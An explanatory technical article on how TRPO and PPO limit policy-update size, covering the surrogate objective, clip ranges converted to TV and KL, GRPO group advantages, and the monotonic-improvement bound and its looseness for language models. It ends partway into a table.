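# Trust-region size in TRPO and PPO: the monotonic-improvement bound, reward variance and the fixed clip range

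## How TRPO and PPO limit the size of a policy update

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, an environment or a grader returns a score, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that actions with good results become more likely. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) are two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) introduced TRPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO as a simpler substitute. Variants of PPO now train language models to solve mathematics and coding problems.

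TRPO and PPO both work in rounds. In each round, they collect a batch of data with the current policy, change the policy so that it does better on that batch, and then discard the batch. Both also limit how far the policy may move within a round. In most training runs, this limit is a single number that engineers choose before training starts and don't change. It is unclear whether one number can suit every batch.

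### Policies, advantages and distances

A policy, here a neural network, gives a probability to each possible action in each state. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one). The return is the total reward from some point onward, usually discounted so that later rewards count for less. A state's value is the average return the policy gets from that state. The advantage of an action, A, is the average return after taking that action minus the state's value, so it measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

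Take a single state with three actions, where the first action earns a return of 1 and the others earn nothing. The old policy picks the first action half the time, so the state's value is 0.5. An update then shifts some probability towards that action:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| New probability | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Advantage | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
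| Probability ratio | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The probability ratio, r, is the new probability of an action divided by the old one. Weighting by r makes it possible to evaluate the new policy using data from the old one. Averaging r × A, where A is the advantage, over actions from the old policy gives 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, which equals the rise in expected return from 0.5 to 0.6.

Work on trust regions often uses two measures of distance between policies. Total variation distance (TV) is the amount of probability that moved, calculated as half the summed absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities. Here it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.06 + 0.04) = 0.1. KL divergence is the average log ratio of one distribution's probabilities to the other's, taken under the first distribution. Its value depends on the order of the policies, and in this example it is 0.0204 from old to new and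 0.0201 from new to old. TRPO puts the old policy first.

### Why the old policy's data goes stale

TRPO and PPO both maximise a surrogate objective, which estimates the new policy's performance from data collected by the old policy. It weights each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, but keeps the states the old policy visited. This correction is exact for a single decision but not for a sequence, because early actions change which states come later.

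A toy example shows how wrong the surrogate can be after a large update. A policy writes two tokens, each X with probability p and Y otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 if exactly one of them is X. Its expected reward is 2p(1 − p), so an old policy with p = 0.2 scores 0.32. The surrogate computed from the old policy's advantages is 0.08 + 1.2p, which rises linearly with p. At p = 0.3, the surrogate is 0.44, close to the true score of 0.42. At p = 0.9, the surrogate is 1.16, more than the largest possible reward, while the true score is 0.18, well below the old policy's 0.32.

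The surrogate differs from the true objective because it uses states visited by the old policy. That policy usually wrote Y first, so most of the data about the second position comes from states in which writing X was the right move. A policy that nearly always opens with X seldom visits those states. The gap between the surrogate and the true objective is 2(p − 0.2)², twice the square of the TV distance between the old and new policies at each position. This gap is negligible when the policy changes little, but it makes the surrogate unreliable when the change is large. The theorem behind TRPO generalizes this pattern into a guarantee by subtracting from the surrogate a penalty that grows with the square of the policy change.

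Finite data adds a second problem. If an action was rare under the old policy, the batch holds few examples of it, and those examples get very large weights if the new policy makes the action common. The textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns that such weights, although valid in theory, can shift the policy suddenly and erase behaviour it had already learned.

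### TRPO's constraint

TRPO's answer is to solve a constrained problem at each round:

maximise the average of r × A over the old policy's data,

subject to the average over visited states of KL(old ‖ new) ≤ δ.

The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy the constraint, and δ is the KL limit. This constraint is looser than the theorem supports. The theorem uses a penalty, with a specific coefficient, on the largest KL divergence in any state. Schulman and colleagues noted that this coefficient would make the steps very small, so they replaced the penalty with a constraint. Constraining the largest divergence would still have required one condition for every state, which is impractical, so they constrained the average over states instead and reported similar performance with either constraint.

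In the PPO paper, Schulman and colleagues gave another reason to prefer a constraint to a penalty. It is hard to find one penalty coefficient that works across different problems, or even within one problem, because the problem's characteristics change during learning. The same argument seems to apply to the constraint's bound, δ.

TRPO is also awkward to run because it approximates the objective with a linear function and the constraint with a quadratic one, and needs information about curvature to find a step.

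### PPO's clipped objective

PPO drops the explicit constraint and alters the objective, so that ordinary gradient steps suffice. For each sampled action it uses

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where the clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. The number ε is the clip range. Schulman and colleagues suggested 0.2, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the usual choice at around 0.1 to 0.3. Some later methods set different ranges above and below 1.

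With ε = 0.2, six cases cover the behaviour:

| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped ratio × A | Smaller of the two | Effect of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the ratio |
| +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | raises the ratio |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | lowers the ratio |
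| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the ratio |

The gradient is zero when the policy has already made a good action over 20% more likely or a bad action over 20% less likely. When the policy has moved the wrong way, for example to a probability ratio of 0.7 for a good action or 1.3 for a bad one, the gradient remains and can correct the mistake. PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms because clipping alone would remove the gradient in those cases too.

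Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, gives a shorter equivalent of the clipped objective, min(r × A, A + ε|A|). The cap scales with the advantage, but the ratio at which the objective reaches it doesn't depend on the advantage's size. With ε = 0.2, an action with an advantage of +5 has a cap of 6 and one with an advantage of +0.1 has a cap of 0.12, and both reach their caps at r = 1.2. A larger advantage gives a stronger gradient until the ratio reaches that point.

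Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after data collection, because the new policy is still identical to the old one and every probability ratio equals 1 (assuming the software computes both sets of probabilities identically). It can affect only the later steps that PPO takes on the same batch.

### Converting a clip range into TV and KL

A clip range and a KL limit are in different units, but a limit on the probability ratio r can be converted into a limit on the total variation (TV) distance between the old and new policies. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) points out that TV in a given state equals half the average of |r − 1| under the old policy. So if every ratio lies within 0.2 of 1, TV is at most 0.1.

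Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, write KL as the average of r − 1 − log r under the old policy, which they can do because the ratios average to 1. For ratios near 1, this is about the average of ½(r − 1)². Keeping ratios within ε of 1 therefore limits KL to about ε²/2, or 0.02 when ε is 0.2. The exact maximum for ε = 0.2 is 0.0204, which occurs when half the old policy's probability is on actions with ratio 1.2 and half on actions with ratio 0.8, as in the three-action example above.

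A KL limit of δ corresponds to a clip range of roughly √(2δ), so a limit of 0.01 matches a clip range of about 0.14. The matching KL limit scales with the square of the clip range, so halving the clip range cuts the limit to a quarter.

The PPO paper reports that in the first policy update for a simulated hopping robot, the clipped objective peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the starting policy. This value is consistent with the conversion from clip range to KL divergence, but because it is an average over states, it can't show that every probability ratio stayed within the clip range.

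The conversion needs every ratio to stay in range, including those of actions that nobody sampled, but PPO checks only the sampled ones. Qi and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. Its ratio is 0.808, just inside a clip range of 0.2, so PPO does not clip the update. But 0.19 of the probability has moved to other tokens, nearly double the supposed maximum TV, and KL is at least 0.18, about nine times the supposed maximum. The tokens that gained probability have huge ratios, but the old policy produced them only once in a hundred times, so they will rarely appear in the batch. In their opposite example, a token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the range, although only about 0.01 of the probability has moved.

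Clipping removes the incentive to move ratios further outside the clip range, but even sampled ratios can still leave it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with two actions that start at probability ½ each, with advantages +1 and −1. With ε = 0.2, both terms of the clipped objective become flat once the new policy reaches 0.6 and 0.4, where KL is 0.0204. The objective has the same value at 0.99 and 0.01, where KL is 1.61, and it stays the same as the second probability approaches zero and KL grows without limit.

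According to Liu, the policy usually stays near the edge of the range because optimisation starts from r = 1 and because samples with positive and negative advantages pull on the same network. The shared network can also push ratios out of the range, since a gradient step for one sample changes the probabilities of all the others. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) and *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (Sun, Kurin and colleagues, 2022) both report that ratios leave the range in practice.

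### Group advantages in language-model training

PPO needs advantages, and to estimate them it normally trains a second network that predicts the value of each state. For a language model that network is often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a variant without it, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt, scores each one, and uses the group's average reward as the baseline:

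advantage of a response = (its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Every token in the response gets this same advantage. The rest is PPO, with a probability ratio for each token and the same clip, plus an optional penalty for drifting from a reference model. That penalty is separate from the trust region. It keeps the policy close to a reference model that stays fixed over many updates, whereas the clip compares the policy with the one that produced the current batch.

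For mathematics problems, the reward is often just 1 or 0, assigned by an automatic checker that compares the final answer with the known one. Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct response an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight when calculating the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54. Qi and colleagues do not divide by the standard deviation, which gives +0.75 and −0.25.

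GRPO is currently used at large scale. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used it to train specialist models for mathematics, coding and other domains. How developers limit the update varies much more than the textbook clip range suggests. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch, so its ratios were all 1 and the clip had no effect. In its first reinforcement-learning stage, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) split each batch into 16 parts, took a step on each, and set the clip range to 10. In the formula, this value allows ratios up to 11 and has no effect at the lower end, since a ratio can't be negative. According to the paper, a lower value can remove the gradient from a significant number of tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

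The best trade-off may differ between batches. If four of the eight responses had been correct, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the advantages +1 and −1. With only one correct, the standard deviation falls to 0.33 and the correct response gets an advantage of +2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages where answers vary little. If none or all of the eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. A clip range of 0.2 removes the incentive to raise the probability of a correct response's tokens once the ratio reaches 1.2, whether one response in eight was correct or four were. Should the limit change with the spread of rewards?

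## Theory: the monotonic-improvement bound and its proof

The theorem behind TRPO bounds the difference between a new policy's true return and its surrogate objective by a constant times the square of the policy change. With the discount factors and response lengths practitioners use, the constant is so large that the theorem guarantees improvement only for tiny updates.

### An exact formula for the change in return

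Write J for a policy's expected return and γ for the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The starting point is an identity from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*:

J(new) = J(old) + the average, over runs of the new policy, of Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ).

Here A is the old policy's advantage, and the sum runs over the steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An action's advantage is, on average, the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. The proof adds these up along a run, which cancels every value except the first and leaves the run's discounted reward minus the value of its starting state. This difference averages to J(new) − J(old).

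The two-token example from the previous section illustrates the identity. The policy writes X with probability p at each of two positions and receives a reward of 1 if exactly one token is X. Suppose p rises from 0.2 to 0.3. At the first position, the new policy's expected advantage is 0.06. At the second, it is −0.1 after an X and +0.1 after a Y. The new policy writes X first 30% of the time, so the second position contributes 0.3 × (−0.1) + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.04. The total is 0.1, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.32 to 0.42.

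An update therefore can't lower the return if the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state. Schulman and colleagues point out that with a neural network and estimated advantages, some states will almost unavoidably have a negative expected advantage. The net effect then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, which the old policy's data doesn't show.

The surrogate objective, L, avoids the problem by weighting states by how often the old policy visits them. In the example, the old policy opens with X only 20% of the time, so the second position contributes 0.06 to L instead of the 0.04 it contributes to J, and L is 0.44 while J is 0.42. L and J have the same value and the same gradient at the old policy, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. The gradient doesn't determine how small the step has to be.

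### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford found a safe step size for one restricted kind of update. Classical policy iteration switches outright to a greedy policy, which picks the action with the highest estimated value in every state. If the value estimates are off by as much as e, the switch can lower a state's value by up to 2γe/(1 − γ), or 198e when γ is 0.99. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, moves only part of the way:

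new policy = (1 − α) × old policy + α × greedy policy.

At each step the agent follows the greedy policy with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let Ā be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the greedy policy's expected advantage. In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues use, the bound is

J(new) ≥ L(new) − 2γĀα² / (1 − γ)².

The surrogate gain grows in proportion to α and the penalty in proportion to α². A small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement whenever the greedy policy has a positive average advantage across the states the old policy visits.

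Kakade and Langford multiply all returns by 1 − γ, so that the largest possible return equals the largest reward, R. If the greedy policy's average advantage on this scale is G, they recommend α = (1 − γ)G/(4R), which guarantees a gain of G²/(8R). With γ = 0.99, R = 1 and G = 0.1, α is 0.00025. The agent would follow the greedy policy on average once in 4,000 steps, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125 on a scale from 0 to 1.

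Kakade and Langford's original bound has 1 − γ(1 − α) in place of one of the two factors of 1 − γ, and they state, without giving the example, that a two-state problem attains it for every α. Such a small number is therefore not the result of careless algebra, and a more generous guarantee would have to use more knowledge of the problem.

### TRPO's theorem and the coupling proof

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since each round would add another network to the mixture. Schulman and colleagues' main theoretical result removes the restriction. For any two policies, let α be the largest TV distance between them in any state, and A_max the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. Then

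J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4γA_max α² / (1 − γ)².

The main proof in the TRPO paper uses a coupling, which runs both policies from the same random seed and arranges the draws so that they pick the same action as often as possible. When the TV distance in a state is α, they can agree with probability 1 − α. In the three-action example, the probabilities move from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.24 and 0.16. Both policies pick action 1 on 50% of seeds, action 2 on 24% and action 3 on 16%. On the remaining 10%, the old policy picks action 2 or 3 and the new one picks action 1.

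In a single state, the old policy's average advantage is zero by definition, so the new policy's expected advantage comes entirely from the seeds on which the two policies choose different actions. This happens with probability at most α, and each change of action shifts the advantage by at most 2A_max, so the expected advantage lies within 2αA_max of zero. In the three-action example, the new policy replaces an advantage of −0.5 with one of +0.5 on 10% of seeds, so its expected advantage is 0.1, which equals the bound.

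Now consider step t of a run. The true return and the surrogate add up the same expected advantages, but the true return takes them in the states that the new policy reaches and the surrogate in the states that the old policy reaches. If the two policies have agreed on every action so far, they are in the same state and there is no error. This happens with probability at least (1 − α)ᵗ. Otherwise they may be in different states, where their expected advantages differ by at most 4αA_max. The error at step t is therefore at most

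4αA_max × (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ).

The penalty is quadratic because an error requires two disagreements, one that sends the runs to different states and a later one that makes the expected advantage there differ from zero. A single disagreement adds no error, because the surrogate already accounts for it.

Adding up the errors with their discounts gives

4γA_max α² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − α))).

Replacing the second bracket with the smaller 1 − γ gives the theorem, but it makes the bound much looser for large updates. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the bracket drops from 0.109 to 0.01, so the penalty rises from about 36 A_max to 396 A_max.

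Even a penalty of 36 A_max exceeds the largest possible surrogate gain, 2αA_max/(1 − γ), which is 20 A_max in this case. The bound therefore can't guarantee improvement for any update that moves a tenth of the probability. At γ = 0.99, the theorem's penalty equals the largest possible gain at a TV distance of about 0.005, and no larger update has a guarantee. In the most favourable case, the step with the largest guaranteed improvement is half that size. A clip range of 0.2 corresponds to a TV distance of up to 0.1.

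Schulman and colleagues give a second proof, which expands the return as a series in the change to the state-to-state transition probabilities. The first-order term is the surrogate gain, and bounding the remaining terms gives the same penalty. Qi and colleagues quote the theorem with a factor of 2 where TRPO has 4. Both of TRPO's proofs give 4, as does the restatement in *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

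### Why maximising the bound never lowers the return

TRPO measures policy change by KL divergence, and the square of the TV distance is never more than the KL divergence. The theorem therefore implies

J(new) ≥ L(new) − C × KL_max, with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²,

where KL_max is the largest KL divergence in any state. At γ = 0.99 the penalty coefficient C is 39,600 A_max. A sharper inequality due to Pinsker, TV² ≤ KL/2, would halve it.

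Cai and colleagues show that the same argument works if KL is replaced by any member of a broad family of divergences, as long as the replacement is at least some fixed positive multiple of TV². Switching divergences changes the constant in the guarantee but not its form.

Call the right-hand side of the inequality M. At the old policy the KL divergence is zero and L equals J, so M(old) = J(old). If the algorithm picks the new policy by maximising M, then

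J(new) ≥ M(new) ≥ M(old) = J(old).

The first inequality is the theorem. The second holds because the old policy was one of the candidates when M was maximised. Mathematicians call this approach minorisation-maximisation. M is never above J and equals it at the current policy, so any increase in M from that point guarantees at least as large an increase in J. The algorithm doesn't need to find the exact maximum, since any policy with M(new) above J(old) improves J.

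In the two-token example, a version of the bound for fixed-length text, derived below, gives a penalty of four times the squared change in p. This is twice the true gap between the surrogate and the return. Starting from p = 0.2, M peaks at p = 0.35, and the true return rises from 0.32 to 0.455. The next two rounds move p to 0.425 and then 0.4625. Each round covers half the remaining distance to the best value, 0.5, and the return never falls. Maximising the surrogate without a penalty would move p to 1, where the policy always writes two Xs and the return is zero.

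### Averaging over states

A batch contains only the states that the old policy visited, so it cannot be used to measure the largest divergence across all states. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (Achiam, 2016) replaced this maximum with an average over the visited states. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) used the result in an algorithm for tasks with safety constraints.

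The argument works with the whole distribution of visited states instead of following individual runs. Using the old policy's states in place of the new policy's causes an error that depends on two things: how large the new policy's expected advantage can be in any state, and how far the distribution of visited states has moved. Redefine Ā as the largest absolute expected advantage of the new policy in any state. Achiam proved that the TV distance between the two state distributions is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the average TV distance between the policies. Together these give

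J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate gain − 2γĀ / (1 − γ)² × average TV.

The bound still contains one maximum over states, inside Ā. Since Ā is at most 2αA_max, replacing Ā with that limit and the average TV with the largest TV recovers TRPO's theorem.

By Pinsker's inequality, the average TV is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence. TRPO limits exactly this average, so the result covers the constraint that TRPO really uses. It also yields a worst case. The old policy always satisfies the constraint, with a surrogate gain of zero, so the best policy inside the trust region has a surrogate gain of at least zero. The return can therefore fall by at most

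√(2δ) × γĀ / (1 − γ)².

Schulman and colleagues ran their simulated-robot experiments with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. At those settings the worst-case loss is 0.1414 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400 Ā.

Even with no trust region, the performance-difference identity limits how far the return can fall. The new policy's expected advantage is never below −Ā, and the discount weights add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so no update can lower the return by more than 100 Ā. At the δ TRPO used, the trust-region guarantee allows a fall fourteen times as large, so it adds nothing. It starts to add something only when δ is below about 0.00005, a two-hundredth of TRPO's value.

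Achiam and colleagues concede that updates with the full guarantee would be too small in practice, and they also switch to a KL limit set by hand. Their theorem gives a good reason to limit the average divergence, but not to set that limit at 0.01.

### Bounds for language models

Language-model training usually doesn't discount rewards, so γ is 1 and every penalty above becomes infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a replacement penalty that applies when a response has at most T tokens and earns a single reward at the end.

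The derivation switches from the old policy to the new one partway through a response. Suppose the old policy writes the first t − 1 tokens and the new policy writes the rest. Comparing this response with one in which the switch comes one token later isolates the effect of using the new policy for token t. The sum of these effects over all positions is the exact change in expected reward. The surrogate makes the same comparison at each position t but has the old policy write every token after t.

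The error at token t is therefore a product of two changes, the change at token t and the change in everything after it. Let TV be the largest TV distance at any token and ξ the largest absolute reward. The average of |r − 1| at token t is at most 2TV. The distribution over the remaining T − t tokens moves by a TV distance of at most (T − t) × TV, which contributes another factor of 2. The error at token t is then at most 4ξ(T − t)TV², and summing over the response gives

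J(new) − J(old) ≥ surrogate gain − 2ξT(T − 1) TV².

The structure matches that of TRPO's theorem, with the response length replacing 1/(1 − γ) and the largest reward replacing the largest advantage.

If responses are 1,000 tokens long and a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the penalty is 1,998,000 × TV². For an update with a surrogate gain of 0.01, or one more correct answer per hundred, the bound guarantees an improvement only if TV stays below about 0.00007 at every token. This limit corresponds to a clip range of roughly 0.00014 by the earlier conversion, over a thousand times narrower than the usual 0.2. DPPO, the algorithm that Qi and colleagues built on this theory, removes a token's gradient only when its estimated TV exceeds 0.15 or 0.2.

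Qi and colleagues also give a penalty that grows in proportion to TV instead of its square. It equals 4ξ times the sum of the expected TV at each token in the response. They describe it as tighter for long responses, but if every token changes equally, it is smaller than the quadratic penalty only when TV exceeds 2/(T − 1). By then the penalty is already about 8ξ, four times the largest possible change in reward. The linear penalty helps more when the change is concentrated in a few tokens. For example, if ten tokens out of 1,000 move by 0.05 and the rest stay the same, the quadratic penalty is about 5,000 and the linear one is 2, which are both too large to certify a gain of 0.01.

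*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the looseness to how the quadratic bound treats drift in the distribution of the text so far. The bound adds another per-token TV distance at every token, without limit, even though a TV distance can't exceed 1. The drift can also be bounded more tightly using KL divergence, which adds up across tokens. TV is at most the square root of half the total KL, so the bound on the drift after t tokens grows with √t instead of t. The table gives the paper's results for 4,096 tokens, a reward between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at any token.

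| Bound | How it limits the drift of the preceding text | Growth with T | Penalty using KL only | Penalty using KL and TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Adds up TV token by token | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
| Coupling | Adds up TV, capped at 1 | T², then T | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Pinsker-marginal | Adds up KL, then takes the square root | T^1.5 | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Mixed | Uses the divergence of the whole response | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

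The last column assumes a maximum TV of 0.005 at any token and a TV distance of 0.05 between whole responses. The per-token figure is slightly below the 0.0071 that the KL limit alone allows. Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound, which uses the expected TV at each position. It never exceeds the Pinsker-marginal figures and falls below them when the change is uneven.

These are large reductions, but every number in the table is still above 1, the largest possible reward. The smallest numbers also depend on the favourable assumption that the KL divergence of the whole response is 0.01, which means the average token changes about forty times less than the limit allows. If every token were at the limit, the mixed bound computed from KL would be about 52, worse than the Pinsker-marginal bound.

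In the 1,000-token case, the Pinsker-marginal bound permits a TV of about 0.00034 for a gain of 0.01. This is nearly five times the TV the quadratic bound permits, but still far below the values used in training.

All of these bounds require the limit to hold for every text the model could produce. Li and colleagues propose enforcing it by masking, which discards a sampled response if any of its tokens exceeds the limit. They acknowledge that discarding a response changes the gradient but not the distance between the two policies. If any response has to be discarded, the limit has been violated and the bound doesn't apply. They also offer a guarantee that doesn't require the limit to hold everywhere, but it subtracts the share of responses discarded. They recommend keeping at least 70% of responses, so this term alone could lower the guarantee by as much as 0.3.

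The error at a token also depends on its position, which a single limit for every token doesn't take into account. In the derivation above, token t has a weight of T − t because a change there affects all later tokens. In a 1,000-token response, the first token has a weight of 999, the 900th has 100 and the last has none. The first 29% of the response carries half of the total weight.

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the pattern to tighten the bound. Besides limiting the TV at each token, it limits the average TV over every prefix of the response. If the token limit is a and the limit on the running average is b, the penalty becomes 2ξT(T − 1)ab instead of 2ξT(T − 1)a². Halving b halves the penalty without changing a, but it restricts early tokens more. The first token can move by no more than b, and a later token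 can reach a only if the tokens before it have moved little. In the 1,000-token case with b at 0.000007, a token could move by 0.0007, but only from the 100th position onwards. Later tokens therefore have more flexibility, but the product of the two limits has to stay as small as before.

### What TRPO drops on the way to practice

Schulman and colleagues list three departures from their theorem. The first is to replace the penalty with a KL limit, which they set to 0.01 in every experiment. Under the penalty, the update is larger when a batch offers more surrogate gain, and zero when it offers none. Under the limit, the algorithm takes the best policy within the same distance for every batch, although the proof doesn't justify using one distance for all of them.

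The second departure is to limit the average KL divergence instead of the maximum. Little experimental evidence supports treating the two as equivalent. Schulman and colleagues could run the maximum version only on cart-pole, a pole-balancing task, with a six-parameter policy. It learned somewhat more slowly than the version that limits the average.

Achiam's theorem justifies using the average better, but only with Ā in the penalty, and Ā is still a maximum over states. In general, an average can't replace a maximum. Li and colleagues prove this with a text that the old policy produces with probability p. If the KL divergence is 1 at that point and zero everywhere else, the expected total is p, which can be arbitrarily small while the maximum stays at 1. An update can therefore stay well within a limit on the average and still greatly change the policy's behaviour in a rare situation, which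 may become common under the new policy.

TRPO has a safeguard against oversized steps. After computing a direction and step length from its linear and quadratic approximations, it shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the measured average KL is within the limit. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check the algorithm occasionally takes a step that ruins performance. But the check uses the surrogate computed from the same batch, so it can't detect a step that improves the surrogate and lowers the true return.

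The third departure concerns the advantages themselves. The theorem assumes that the algorithm knows them exactly, whereas in practice it estimates them from a finite batch. Schulman and colleagues left this error out for simplicity, noting that Kakade and Langford had dealt with it and that the same arguments would carry over. Achiam works it out explicitly. If the estimated advantages in a state can be wrong by as much as c, the factor multiplying that state's TV distance rises from 2γĀ/(1 − γ) to

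2 × (c + γĀ / (1 − γ)).

As the update shrinks, the part of the penalty that contains Ā falls with the square of the policy change, because Ā is at most 2αA_max. A small enough step therefore makes this part negligible next to the surrogate gain. The part that contains c falls only in proportion to the change, as the estimated gain does, so a smaller step doesn't restore the guarantee if the errors are large enough to cancel the estimated gain.

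## Theory: how advantages, reward variance and noise affect the permitted update

Rewards in a batch can vary more because the units changed, the actions differ more in quality, or the measurements contain more error. Under the improvement bound, a change of units shouldn't change the update. Larger real differences between actions justify a larger update, provided the largest advantage stays the same, and larger errors justify a smaller one. The standard deviation of the rewards can rise in all three cases, so it doesn't by itself show which way to adjust a trust region.

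### Changing the units of reward

Multiplying every reward by ten makes every return, value and advantage ten times as large. The surrogate gain and the penalty coefficient C, which is proportional to A_max, also grow tenfold. The whole bound is therefore multiplied by ten, and the same update still maximizes it.

A fixed penalty coefficient lacks this property. In the two-token example, starting from p = 0.2, the surrogate rises by 1.2 per unit of p and the penalty is four times the squared change, so the bound peaks at a change of 1.2/8 = 0.15. If a correct answer earned 10 instead of 1 but the coefficient stayed at 4, the peak would be at a change of 12/8 = 1.5, more than p can move. The algorithm would then move p to 1, where the return is zero. With a reward of 0.1, it would move p by only 0.015. This is probably part of why Schulman and colleagues, in the PPO paper, found it hard to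 choose one coefficient for different problems.

A fixed KL limit does have the property. Queeney, Paschalidis and Cassandras (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Policy Optimization*, write TRPO's step in closed form as

change in parameters = v × √(2δ / vᵀFv).

Here F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how fast the KL divergence grows as the parameters change, and v is the policy gradient multiplied by the inverse of F. Multiplying the rewards by ten makes v ten times as long and the square root a tenth as large, so the step stays the same. PPO's clip range also doesn't depend on the units of reward, because the clip takes effect at the same probability ratio whatever the size of an action's advantage. The gradients that move the ratio grow with the rewards, but optimisers such as Adam divide out most of that growth.

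Adding a constant to the rewards can change the penalty without changing either the surrogate gain or the true gain. In Qi and colleagues' bound for language models, the penalty is proportional to the largest absolute reward, ξ. Scoring answers −½ and +½ instead of 0 and 1 halves ξ and therefore the penalty. In the two-token example, the penalty becomes twice the squared change in p, which is exactly the gap between the surrogate and the true return.

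Liu shows that adding the same number to every advantage in a state generally changes the policy that maximises PPO's clipped objective. In an ordinary policy gradient, this constant would cancel on average, so the choice of baseline affects only the noise. With clipping, an error in the baseline can also change which policy maximises the objective.

### The best update in a single state

To see how the spread of advantages matters, take one state and a fixed price λ for each unit of KL divergence. The best new policy maximises

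expected advantage − λ × KL(new ‖ old).

*An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Chen, Peng and Zhang, 2018) and *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both start from this problem. They put the new policy first in the KL divergence, where TRPO puts the old one first. The bound holds either way because it is derived from TV distance, which is the same in both directions.

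Setting the derivative to zero for each action gives

new probability = old probability × exp(A/λ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every action's probability changes by a factor that depends exponentially on its advantage, and a lower λ makes the changes larger. The update in the three-action example has this form, with λ = 2.47.

When λ is large compared with the advantages, the probability ratio is about 1 + A/λ. Two approximations follow, in which Var(A) is the variance of the advantages under the old policy:

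expected advantage of the new policy ≈ Var(A)/λ,

KL ≈ Var(A)/(2λ²).

In the three-action example Var(A) is 0.25, so the approximations give 0.101 and 0.0206. The exact values are 0.1 and 0.0201.

Improvement therefore depends on real differences in value between actions. If all actions in a state are equally good, Var(A) is zero, and no update can improve on the old policy there.

### Variance relative to the largest advantage

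The improvement bound sets its own price for KL divergence. Suppose every state has the same distribution of advantages, and the policy can change freely in each. The discounted weights of the visited states add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the surrogate gain is the new policy's expected advantage in one state divided by 1 − γ. Subtracting the penalty C × KL and rescaling gives the single-state problem again, with

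λ = C(1 − γ) = 4γA_max / (1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 this is 396 A_max. Substituting it into the approximation for KL gives the size of the update that maximises the bound:

KL ≈ (1 − γ)² / (32γ²) × Var(A)/A_max².

The units cancel, leaving the ratio of the advantages' variance to the square of the largest advantage, which can't exceed 1. If this ratio is 0.1, the best KL at γ = 0.99 is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Schulman and colleagues set TRPO's limit to 0.01, about 30,000 times as much. Using the sharper form of Pinsker's inequality would raise the theoretical KL only fourfold.

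The ratio has a simple form when every action is either right or wrong and a right action earns 1 more reward than a wrong one. If the old policy is right with probability p, right actions have an advantage of 1 − p and wrong actions have an advantage of −p. The table shows the result when every state is like this.

| Old policy's chance of a right action | Var(A) | A_max | Var(A)/A_max² | KL that maximises the bound |
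|---|---|---|---|---|
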